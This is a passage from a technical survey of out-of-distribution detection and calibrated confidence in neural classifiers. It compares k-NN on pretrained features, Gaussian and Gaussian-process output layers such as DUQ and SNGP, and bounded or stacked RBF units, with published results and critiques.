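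Both methods also benefit from some tuning on the images used to report accuracy. *Growing to See* uses validation accuracy to choose the best of four values of k for k-NN and the best of seven learning rates for the linear classifier.

Comparing figures from different papers can be even more misleading. *CanViT* (2026) notes that the published linear results for the smaller versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, used only ImageNet-ReaL, which has corrected labels for the ImageNet validation images. The DINOv2 probe scores 86.3% with the original labels and 89.5% with the corrected ones, so subtracting a k-NN result on the original labels from a linear result on the corrected ones would add about three points to the apparent loss in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues report 87.1% for k-NN with the corrected labels, which is 2.4 points below the probe's score on the same labels.

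Pretrained features have also greatly raised the standard for linear classifiers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear probes on its largest model, with 7 billion parameters, reach 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 99.5% and 94.5% for the largest DINOv2 model. These networks were trained on far more images than the 50,000 in each CIFAR training set, so the improvement over Barbu and Mou's networks does not come from the linear classifier.

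### Fewer examples, but larger losses on unusual images

Better features also reduce the number of examples that k-NN needs. Geirhos and colleagues classified about 59% of the ImageNet validation images correctly with only one stored image for each of the 1,000 classes. They also found that the smallest DINOv2 model, with 21 million parameters, needed all 1.28 million training images to match the accuracy that the 300-million-parameter model reached with about 70,000. The shortage of nearby examples therefore depends on the space in which we measure distance as well as on the photographs.

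k-NN still needs much more memory than a linear classifier. The 300-million-parameter model describes each image with 1,024 numbers, so storing the ImageNet training set takes about 1.3 billion numbers, compared with about a million weights for a linear classifier on the same features. However, k-NN can learn new classes without retraining. When Geirhos and colleagues added images from 64 classes outside ImageNet to the stored set, k-NN correctly classified about 87% of new images from those classes, and its ImageNet accuracy barely changed.

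The gap between k-NN and the linear probe can be much larger on unusual images of familiar classes. Geirhos and colleagues tested both on several variants of ImageNet. The images still belong to ImageNet classes, so a classifier should label them correctly rather than reject them.

| Test images | Linear probe | k-NN with ImageNet training images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2: newly collected photographs | 78.0% | 75.6% |
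| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because they fooled earlier classifiers | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | 59.3% | 61.5% |

k-NN loses about 12 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R but gains 2 on the drawings. Storing a far larger collection of images, with labels produced by another classifier, raised its accuracy to 73.7% on ImageNet-R and 68.0% on the drawings. On ImageNet-A it rose only to 61.1%, still 10 points below the linear probe.

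Some of the remaining errors come from the vote rather than the choice of neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, each test image along with its 50 nearest ImageNet images and their labels. It classified 88.5% of the ordinary validation images correctly, more than the linear probe, but only 69.6% when it saw the test image without neighbours. The neighbours therefore contained more information about the right label than a simple vote could extract. However, using that information required a second large network, which isn't guaranteed to have low confidence far from the data.

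## Gaussian and Gaussian-process output layers on learned features

A Gaussian classifier on frozen, pretrained features can come close to a linear one in accuracy. The most common compromise between accuracy and behaviour far from the data is to train the feature layers and the output layer together. ReLU layers turn the input x into a feature vector φ(x), and the output layer chooses the class using distances between feature vectors. Barbu and Mou tested a plain Gaussian layer with much the same design, and it was far less accurate than a standard network on CIFAR. Other versions lose much less accuracy because they change the loss function or how the centres move. All of them weaken the guarantee of low confidence far from the data.

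### The guarantee moves to feature space

Hein and colleagues' theorem about RBF networks still holds for a Gaussian layer on features if r(x) is the distance from φ(x) to the nearest centre. Confidence is therefore low whenever the features are far from every centre. But the theorem does not cover the ReLU layers, which may map a distant input to the same features as a training input.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The class depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. Suppose two ReLU units compute the single feature φ(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁), which equals x₁. The output layer is the sum of Gaussians from the earlier two-point example, with γ = 1, weights of 4,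 and centres at −1 for class A and 1 for class B. The table compares this layer with the same Gaussians placed directly in the input plane, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Confidence with Gaussians on the input | Confidence with Gaussians on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| (3, 0) | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| (1, 1000) | 50% | 98.1% |
| (100, 1000) | 50% | 50% |

The input (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but its feature is exactly at the centre of class B. This is an example of feature collapse, which even the k-NN distance between features cannot detect.

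In this example, confidence eventually falls to 50% along any ray from the origin. On the ray through (1, 1000), it is down to 51.8% by (3, 3000). But the strict definition of low far-field confidence requires a single radius beyond which confidence is low everywhere. No such radius exists here, because confidence at (1, t) is 98.1% however large t is.

Other ReLU features behave similarly. Far out on a ray, φ(αx) = αVx + c for some fixed matrix V and vector c, so the features move away from every centre unless Vx = 0. Replacing the linear output layer with a Gaussian one therefore prevents near-certain predictions far out on most rays. The exceptions include regions where V is zero and the features are constant. For example, if φ(x) = max(0, x₁), every input with a negative x₁ has the feature 0, so the model can be near-certain of a class centred at 0 across half the plane.

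Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from the training data whether (1, 1000) should count as OOD. If x₂ is a medical measurement, an extreme value is worth noticing, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. In both cases, training for accuracy does not favour keeping x₂ in the features, because x₂ does not help predict the label.

### Deep-RBF networks with a reject option

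LeNet-5, which had the lowest error in the earlier table of MNIST results, already had an output layer of this kind. It chose the class whose stored vector was closest to the image's features. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) recall in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* that researchers then switched to softmax, largely because it needed fewer tricks to train. They returned to the older design with a distance for each class k,

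d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀφ(x) + b_k‖

where A_k and b_k are learned, and the bars stand for a sum of absolute values or of squares. For a training example of class y, the loss is

d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j)

If λ = 50 and the distances are 3 to the correct class and 20 and 70 to two others, the loss is 3 + 30 + 0 = 33. Training pulls the example towards its own class and pushes it away from any other class closer than λ. Because the loss uses the distances rather than Gaussians of them, the pull does not weaken when an example is far from its class.

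After training, the network rejects an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold T. With the rejection rule off, the best version classified 99.23% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional layers with a softmax output, a difference of 17 digits out of 10,000. The Gaussian-style output therefore did not reduce accuracy on this easy dataset.

However, that version does not guarantee rejection even in feature space. The features had ten dimensions, but A_k reduced them to two for each class, so a feature vector can move any distance in the other eight directions without changing d_k. With the same distance measure but A_k set to the identity matrix, so that all ten directions counted, accuracy was 98.4% to 98.6%. Ignoring some directions evidently helped the classifier, but it also made some distant features acceptable.

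Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that inputs the network should reject can fall in accepted regions of feature space, though they consider this uncommon. If examples of such inputs are available, an extra loss term can push them at least λ away from every class.

### DUQ: one centroid per class and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class c a centroid e_c with n entries and a learned matrix W_c. The class score is a Gaussian of the distance between them:

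K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its measure of certainty. Like Khanna and colleagues' network, DUQ makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. For an example of class y, the loss is

−log K_y − Σ_{c≠y} log(1 − K_c)

The logarithm removes the vanishing gradient that makes Gaussian units hard to train, because −log K_y is a squared distance divided by 2nσ². With γ = 1 and an example at a distance of 5, the gradient is 10 instead of about 10⁻¹⁰.

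Each centroid is a running average of W_c φ(x) over recent examples of its class, so it stays close to those examples. It is not updated by gradient descent. It moves slowly because a new batch usually has a weight of only 0.1% to 1% in the average.

None of this prevents feature collapse, so DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

λ (‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇_x measures how strongly the sum of the scores responds to small changes in the input. The two-sided penalty discourages both very strong and very weak responses. On the data shaped like two interlocking crescents, DUQ assigned high certainty only near the training points. With no penalty, or with a one-sided penalty that discouraged only strong responses, it also assigned high certainty in some areas well away from those points.

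Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this "speculative". The gradient at any input is a single direction, and the penalty does not require the scores to respond to changes at right angles to it. In the example above, the scores never respond to x₂, so the penalty depends only on their slope along x₁ and does not rule out the collapse.

The table shows their results on two pairs of datasets. The AUROC for the ensemble is for five networks.

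| Classifier | Accuracy, FashionMNIST | AUROC against MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 92.4% | 0.843 | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| DUQ without penalty | 92.4% | 0.948 | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ with penalty | 92.4% | 0.955 | 93.2% | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of softmax networks | 93.6% | 0.861 | 95.2% | 0.933 |

On clothing, the Gaussian output accounts for nearly all of the improvement in AUROC, and the penalty adds 0.007, which is no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian output alone detects house numbers less well than softmax does, but adding the penalty makes it better than softmax. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the variety within each CIFAR-10 class encourages the network to map diverse images to the same centroid.

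The penalty lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point. It also slows training from 27 to 103 seconds per pass through the data. Once trained, DUQ takes only 25% longer to run than a single softmax network.

DUQ's Gaussian width, σ, was tuned only for accuracy, which can leave the units too wide to detect distant inputs. On the crescents, accuracy did not depend on σ, but certainty was confined to the region near the data only when σ was small. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate σ happened to be small too, at 0.1.

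### SNGP: features that preserve distances

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a network's output layer must respond to distances between features, and that those features must preserve meaningful distances between inputs.

They also justify equal class probabilities on OOD inputs as the safest answer when the true label could be anything. Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared errors in the class probabilities (the Brier score). With two classes, a 90–10 prediction has a penalty of 1.62 if the unlikely class is correct, whereas a 50–50 prediction always has a penalty of 0.5. Equal probabilities therefore give the smallest worst-case penalty. In a longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues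 (2022) acknowledge that this is conservative. For example, if a classifier trained on trucks but not pickup trucks is given a pickup, favouring "truck" is sensible.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) preserves distances using residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, h(x) = x + g(x). If g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α < 1, it cannot completely cancel the change in x. After L blocks, the distance between two feature vectors is at least (1 − α)^L and at most (1 + α)^L times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalisation limits α by shrinking any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor.

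The bounds get weaker with depth. For 12 blocks and α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 28% or grow to 314% of their original size. With α = 0.5, they can shrink to 0.02% or grow about 130-fold, so a distant input could still end up very close to a class centre.

The proof also does not apply to ordinary image networks, which compress their inputs. The wide ResNet in several of these experiments turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image into 640 features. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, at least 2,432 independent directions leave all the features unchanged, so no positive lower bound can hold for all pairs of images. Liu and colleagues answer the general concern about compression by arguing that it can still approximately preserve distances. This is plausible for photographs that lie near a low-dimensional surface, but an OOD image may lie off that surface in a direction that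 does not change the features.

### SNGP's Gaussian-process output layer

A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random. Before training, the function's value at every point has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between its values at two points is a Gaussian function of the distance between them, here exp(−distance²/2). Each observation reduces the variance nearby. After one exact observation, the variance is 0 at that point, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

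An exact Gaussian process is too expensive for large datasets, so SNGP uses random Fourier features. It passes the feature vector h = φ(x) through D = 1,024 cosines:

Φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

where W and b are random and fixed. The product Φ(h)·Φ(h′) is approximately exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), so a linear layer on the cosines approximates a Gaussian process. The score of class c is Φ(h)·β_c, and its variance is

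var_c(x) = Φ(h)ᵀ [I + Σ_i p_ic(1 − p_ic) Φ_iΦ_iᵀ]⁻¹ Φ(h)

where I is the identity matrix, Φ_i is the vector of cosines for training example i, and p_ic is the probability that the model gives it for class c. To obtain class probabilities, SNGP averages the softmax over random scores with this mean and variance.

SNGP's output layer is closely related to an RBF network. At the optimum of its training objective, β_c = Σ_i (y_ic − p_ic)Φ_i, where y_ic is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Each score is therefore a weighted sum of approximate Gaussians centred on the features of the training examples. Far from all of these features, exact Gaussians would vanish and leave equal class probabilities. The approximate ones fluctuate around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 1,024 cosines, so the guarantee does not hold exactly even in feature space.

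The variance never rises much above 1, so it cannot lower confidence much when the scores are large. If one of two classes has a score 4 higher than the other, its probability is 98.2% with no variance and about 96% when the scores are independent and each has a variance of 1. Low confidence far from the training features therefore depends mainly on the scores shrinking.

### What each part of SNGP contributes

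Liu and colleagues tested each component separately on a wide ResNet and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). When OOD images are the positive class, random guessing has an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the test set. That share is about 0.72 for SVHN and 0.5 for the other CIFAR dataset, so these AUPRs are not comparable with AUROCs.

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10: SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100: SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 |
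|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

On CIFAR-100, neither component improves detection by itself, but the combination does, which is consistent with the argument that both properties are necessary. The standard network's 0.781 on SVHN is strangely low, since every other method in the table reaches at least 0.96, so it is a poor baseline for judging the size of the improvement. The uncertainty score may also favour SNGP, because Liu and colleagues chose it after finding that it worked better for distance-aware models.

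SNGP was almost as accurate as the standard network on CIFAR-10 (95.9% against 96.0%) and as accurate on CIFAR-100 (79.9% against 79.8%). DUQ was 1.3 points less accurate than the standard network on both. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the standard network and 38 for the ensemble. In the longer version of their paper, Liu and colleagues also adapted SNGP to ImageNet and to genomic sequences.

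The method works with text too. Liu and colleagues added it to BERT, a transformer language model, and trained it to recognise which of 150 services a user was asking for. The OOD inputs were 1,500 requests that matched none of these services. The AUROC rose from 0.897 for ordinary BERT to 0.922 with spectral normalisation, 0.941 with the Gaussian process and 0.969 with both. Sentences can't be compared pixel by pixel as images can, so the method depends on how well BERT's representation reflects meaning.

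### Deep kernel learning with the same constraint

Deep kernel learning also places a Gaussian process on learned features, but approximates it with a small set of movable centres called inducing points. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) investigates why earlier versions gave poor uncertainty estimates.

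They trace the problem to the training objective, which includes the term log|K + s²I|, where K is the matrix of similarities between training examples and s² is the noise variance. This term decreases as the examples' features move closer together. For two examples and s² = 0.01, it is 0.02 when their features are far apart and −3.9 when they are identical. Even after the model fits the labels, moving the features closer together lowers the loss.

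In a plot of two round clusters, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, and a point from an empty area landed on one of the classes. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation preserved the relative distances between points.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call the constrained model DUE, for deterministic uncertainty estimation. They choose the starting centres, or inducing points, by running k-means on the features, much as traditional RBF training does on the inputs. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and the model ran only 3% slower than a softmax network.

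DUE reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 0.958 against SVHN, while a similar model without the constraint reached 93.7% and 0.876. Another kind of deep kernel learning had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, which is no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. These comparisons are weaker evidence for the constraint than they appear, because the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a wide ResNet.

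The same paper identifies two weaknesses in SNGP. One is that its spectral normalisation, unlike DUE's, does not cover batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale features inside the network, and in trained ResNets they could stretch differences by a factor of up to about 12.

SNGP's other weakness is that its uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even where there are no data. SNGP has a fixed number of output weights, and enough examples determine all of them precisely, which lowers the variance for every input. In a one-dimensional regression with a gap in the data, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap after 1,000 training points. After a million, it was as certain there as where it had data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap stayed about the same.

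### Reruns on the same datasets

Barbu and Mou ran DUQ and SNGP alongside the networks in the previous section. The AUROCs are averages over three OOD test sets.

| Training set | Measure | Standard network | DUQ | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test error | 0.53% | 0.57% | 0.54% |
| MNIST | AUROC | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test error | 5.99% | 6.73% | 6.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.891 |
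| CIFAR-100 | Test error | 26.18% | 31.60% | 26.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.768 |

DUQ's scores are also Gaussians of distances between features, but its error on CIFAR-10 is only a little over a third of the plain Gaussian layer's. This supports the view that the plain layer lost accuracy mainly because it was hard to train.

DUQ is much less reliable with a hundred classes. It lost 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 5.4 points in Barbu and Mou's. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes with few examples each. A batch of 128 images would have just over one example of each class on average.

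SNGP kept nearly all of the standard network's accuracy in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Barbu and Mou, but its advantage in detection was less consistent. Barbu and Mou confirmed the advantage for networks trained on CIFAR-10. In their tests with networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP detected SVHN slightly better than the standard network (0.800 against 0.781) but CIFAR-10 slightly worse (0.739 against 0.750). Liu and colleagues had found a clear improvement on both, but they used a larger network, which may explain the disagreement.

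### Whether preserving distances helps

Barbu and Mou object to DUQ's reliance on smoothness, since a function that changes slowly can still give high confidence far from the data. In the toy example, the feature φ(x) = x₁ never changes faster than the input, but the point (1, 1000) still gets 98.1% confidence. Van Amersfoort and colleagues agree that smoothness is not enough, because even a constant function is smooth. They therefore made their penalty two-sided, though this does not prove that confidence will be low far from the data either.

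A lower bound on distances would rule out collapse, but Postels and colleagues argue that it can make the features too sensitive or discard useful information, depending on the distance measure. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5 without changing what it shows. A good classifier should largely ignore this change, but a strict lower bound forces the features to change too. Liu and colleagues want to preserve meaningful distances instead of pixel distances, but spectral normalisation limits changes in Euclidean distance, whether or not those distances are meaningful.

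Postels and colleagues tested whether stronger regularisation improves uncertainty, as it generally should if preserving distances helps. They trained small networks on MNIST, tested them on rotated digits, and measured how well uncertainty separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse separation (correlation −0.83). They found a clear positive relationship only for a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, which preserves information without fixing a distance. The networks were plain, with three hidden layers. If they had no residual connections, spectral normalisation could not have prevented collapse, so the test is more informative about DUQ than about SNGP.

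Postels and colleagues also tested larger networks on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. These images still have a correct label, so a useful uncertainty score should be high when the classifier is wrong. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones was 0.762 for ordinary softmax entropy, 0.788 for SNGP and 0.824 for an ensemble. They conclude that SNGP was the only single-network method of this kind that consistently beat softmax, but their figures for simulated driving scenes do not quite support this, with 0.853 for SNGP and 0.854 for softmax.

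The lowest AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100, 0.635, came from a method that applies spectral normalisation but scores an image only by the density of training features around it. Postels and colleagues argue that this is because the position of an image's features doesn't reliably indicate whether its label is right. A blurred truck may have unusual features but still be easy to recognise, and a clear photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may have very common features.

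## Units between ReLU and Gaussian, and networks with several Gaussian layers

Gaussian output layers on learned features can be almost as accurate as ordinary output layers, but the ReLU layers below them can still give a distant input the features of a training image. Another approach is to change the hidden units. Barbu and Mou gradually reshape the last hidden layer of a trained ReLU network until each unit responds only inside a sphere. Other researchers stack several layers of Gaussian units. This can remove ReLUs from the classifier entirely, but it makes the classifier harder to train.

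### Bending a ReLU unit into a sphere

Barbu and Mou's compact support neuron has a weight vector w, an offset b, a size parameter R and a shape parameter α between 0 and 1. Its output is

f_α(x) = max(0, α(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖² − b) + 2w·x + b)

"Compact support" means that the output is zero outside a bounded region. At α = 0 the first term vanishes, leaving max(0, 2w·x + b), an ordinary ReLU unit with weight vector 2w. At α = 1 the offset cancels and the formula becomes max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), a bump that peaks at w and reaches zero at a distance of √R.

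For values in between, take α outside the brackets. The terms that contain x are then −‖x‖² + 2w·x/α, which equals −‖x − w/α‖² + ‖w‖²/α². The unit's output is therefore

f_α(x) = max(0, α(ρ² − ‖x − w/α‖²)), where ρ² = R + b(1/α − 1) + ‖w‖²(1/α² − 1)

For any α above 0, the output is zero outside a sphere with centre w/α and radius ρ. As α approaches 0, the centre moves to infinity and the near side of the sphere flattens into the straight boundary of a ReLU unit.

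Barbu and Mou rescale the features so that a typical feature vector has a length of about 1. The table shows what happens to a unit with ‖w‖ = 1, b = 0 and R = 0.01. The last column gives the largest angle from w at which a feature vector of length 1 still activates the unit.

| α | Distance of centre from origin | Radius of sphere | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | infinite | 90° |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.95 | 84° |
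| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 60° |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 37° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 6° |

Even a small α excludes most of a high-dimensional space. With 512 features, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to w, so the unit responds to half of them at α = 0 but only about 1% at α = 0.1. Barbu and Mou argue on similar grounds that α need not reach 1. However, the features of OOD images are not random directions, and feature collapse can place them inside a sphere.

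The output layer sums the outputs of these units without a bias. If an image's features lie outside every sphere, all the class scores are zero, and softmax gives each of the C classes a probability of exactly 1/C. With Gaussian units, the probabilities only approach 1/C.

### Training by raising α

A unit that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, so a sphere that contains no training examples never moves. This would happen often if training started at α = 1, because two random feature vectors of length 1 are about 1.4 apart in high dimensions, while the sphere in the table has a radius of 0.1. Barbu and Mou therefore start at α = 0, where each unit responds to many examples.

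They first train an ordinary network and freeze every layer up to the features. They then train the last two layers for 510 epochs (passes through the training data), keeping α at 0 for the first 10 and gradually raising it towards 1 over the rest. The radii can change along with the weights. For the fully trained version, they reconnect the feature layers and train the whole network for another six epochs, increasing α by 0.005 in each of the last four.

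This procedure worked all the way to α = 1 on data shaped like two interlocking crescents. With 128 units and 200 training examples, confidence ended up at about 50% everywhere except near the training points. The error also fell as α rose, because the initial ReLU network was too small to fit the crescents well.

On images, training and test errors stayed flat at first but rose as α approached 1. Barbu and Mou attribute the rise to the large distances between examples in high dimensions, which mean a unit needs a large sphere to cover any of them. Since the training error rises too, the problem is not only a failure to generalise. A limited number of small spheres may miss many of the training images.

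Their practical advice is to use the largest α that keeps the validation error acceptable, for example no higher than at α = 0.

### Accuracy and detection with bounded units

The table compares a standard network with the two versions of the bounded network and an ensemble of five standard networks. Each AUROC is an average over three OOD test sets.

| Training set | Measure | Standard network | Bounded units, frozen features | Bounded units, fully trained | Ensemble of five |
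|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test error | 0.53% | 0.52% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| MNIST | AUROC | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test error | 5.99% | 7.28% | 6.18% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.865 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test error | 26.18% | 30.89% | 24.46% | 22.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.766 | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.804 |

On CIFAR-10, the fully trained version made about a third as many errors as the plain Gaussian layer, which had an error of 18.40%. This suggests that bounded responses do not have to raise the error much if training starts from a good ReLU network. But the error is low partly because Barbu and Mou chose, for each dataset, the largest α at which the test error was still comparable to that of other methods. Units with a smaller α are also closer to ReLUs than Gaussian units are.

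The fully trained version has the lowest test error of any single network compared on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but the standard network is slightly better on CIFAR-10, contrary to Barbu and Mou's statement that the fully trained version has the lowest errors. The 1.7-point improvement on CIFAR-100 may have causes other than the units, because the standard network's results came from different training code.

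The improvement in detection on CIFAR-100 is mostly on images of house numbers, where the AUROC rises from 0.781 to 0.860. Against CIFAR-10, a near-OOD test, it rises only from 0.750 to 0.762. The network trained on MNIST has an AUROC of 1.00 on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.899 for the plain Gaussian layer. On CIFAR-10, SNGP still had a higher average AUROC (0.891).

Barbu and Mou acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend to images, because ordinary layers still compute the features. In their words, "high confidence erroneous predictions are still possible". They suggest using several bounded layers but leave this to future work.

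### Gaussian units that measure the largest difference

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that better optimisation might make highly non-linear networks practical. De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, took up this suggestion with a Gaussian unit that depends on a single input value at a time:

g(x) = exp(−max_i (u_i(x_i − w_i))²)

Here w is the centre, and u_i sets how sensitive the unit is to the i-th input value. The distance is an infinity norm, which is the largest of the scaled differences rather than the square root of the sum of their squares.

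This makes the unit resistant to many small changes at once. Suppose an attacker shifts each of 784 pixels by 0.01 and every u_i is 3. The largest scaled difference then changes by at most 0.03, and the output by at most about 0.026. With Euclidean distance, the small shifts can add up, so the limit on the output change is 28 times as high, about 0.72.

Like other Gaussian units, these have tiny gradients far from their centres. De Alfaro trains them with "pseudogradients", which replace the true slope with a larger one during training but leave the unit's output unchanged. The slope of e^(−z) has size e^(−z), which is replaced with 1/√(1 + z). At z = 25, this increases it from about 10^−11 to about 0.2. A second replacement lets input values affect training if their differences from the centre are close to the largest difference, as well as the value with the largest difference itself.

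Training with pseudogradients instead of true gradients raised MNIST accuracy from 86.35% to 96.79% in a network with three layers of 512 units and an output layer of ten. The units were the same in both cases, so the 10-point difference was due to training. The best version reached 96.96%, compared with 98.62% for a ReLU network of the same size. It made more than twice as many errors as the ReLU network, and the experiments do not show whether better training would remove the extra errors. De Alfaro also found Gaussian units with ordinary Euclidean distance harder to train, even with pseudogradients.

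An iterated gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to 0.06% and the Gaussian network's only to 93.27%. However, de Alfaro notes that gradients near ordinary inputs give an attacker little information about this kind of network. A broader search also left the Gaussian network at 93.3%, but it left the ReLU network at 67.4%, so it missed many successful attacks that the simpler method had found. A better attack may therefore reduce the Gaussian network's accuracy further.

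De Alfaro did not test on OOD datasets, and the most accurate network may stay confident far from the data. This network alternates between the units above and a second kind that outputs 1 − g(x), which approaches 1 far from its centre. Every u_i is at least 0.01, so far enough away all the first-layer units reach their limits of 0 or 1. The network then gives every very distant input the same output, and training does not prevent that output from being a confident label.

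### Gaussian units in a convolutional design

Wurzberger and Schwenker (2024), in *Learning in Deep Radial Basis Function Networks*, gave Gaussian units the main advantage of convolutional networks. Each unit stores a small patch as its centre, slides it across the image and responds wherever the image resembles it. Expanding the squared distance between an image patch x and a centre c gives

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·c + ‖c‖²

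The middle term is an ordinary convolution, so standard software can compute the distances efficiently. The convolution-like layers use a more general distance, ‖Gᵀ(x − c)‖², where the learned matrix G lets each unit weight some directions more than others, or ignore some directions entirely.

For images, the network has six such layers, with pooling after every second one, followed by a standard RBF network with 128 units and a softmax output. Before training, k-means sets the centres one layer at a time, using patches from the output of the previous layer. The initial widths depend on the distances between neighbouring centres. Backpropagation then adjusts all the parameters together.

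The network classified 99.50% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and an ensemble of five networks classified 99.67% correctly. The single network's 0.50% error is much lower than the 3.6% error of the RBF network in the 1998 comparison, but that earlier network did not use the layout of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 80.72% accuracy and an ensemble of five reached 85.01%. Wurzberger and Schwenker note that this is similar to the accuracy of early convolutional networks and far below that of more recent image classifiers, which exceed 99%.

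The network has only about 270,000 parameters, which may explain part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10. Without a ReLU network of the same size and design for comparison, the results do not show how much accuracy is lost by using Gaussian units. Wurzberger and Schwenker also tested their network on speech emotion recognition, where it reached 72.15% on a set of 535 German recordings, compared with a published 72.06% for a convolutional network.

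They did not test OOD detection. Khanna and colleagues stacked several Gaussian layers and found that the network no longer detected distant inputs the way a single-layer network does.

### How one class takes over the empty space

A second Gaussian layer can have a unit centred at the zero vector. When an input is far from every centre in the first layer, all of that layer's outputs are close to zero, so the vector passed to the second layer is very close to that unit's centre.

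Training favours this solution because it needs fewer centres. Khanna and colleagues found that their networks learned centres for all the classes except one. Successive layers mapped the remaining class to zero, and a unit near the output, centred at zero, gave it the right label. These networks classify the training data accurately, but they also confidently assign distant inputs to that class.

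The earlier two-point example, with class A at −1 and class B at 1, shows how this happens. Let the first layer have a single unit, centred on class B:

h(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²)

The output layer has a Gaussian unit for each class, with γ = 4, centred at h = 0 for class A and h = 1 for class B. At x = 1, h is 1 and class B gets a probability of 100%. At x = −1, h is 0.018 and class A gets 99.9%. The network classifies both training points correctly, but at x = 100, h is 0 and class A gets 100%. Even at x = 3, which is closer to class B's training point, class A gets 99.9%.

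Making a separate yes-or-no decision for each class does not prevent this, because the training data contain no distant inputs whose right answer is "none of these".

### The depression mechanism

Khanna and colleagues add a number q to the output of each layer, which records whether the input has been close to at least one centre in every layer so far. They call this a depression mechanism. It starts with q_0 = 1 and works as follows:

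1. Each unit c in a layer computes its Gaussian output s_c.
2. The layer multiplies every s_c by min(1, 1.05 q), where q comes from the previous layer.
3. The largest of these products becomes the new q.
4. Weighted sums of the products, without a bias, become the features for the next layer.

The output layer also multiplies each class's Gaussian output by min(1, 1.05 q). If an input is far from every centre in one layer, q drops to nearly zero and suppresses all the later layers. Khanna and colleagues compare the zero vector to a "black hole", because an input mapped to it can't escape. The factor of 1.05 lets q recover a little between layers, so training inputs slightly off-centre are not suppressed more with each layer.

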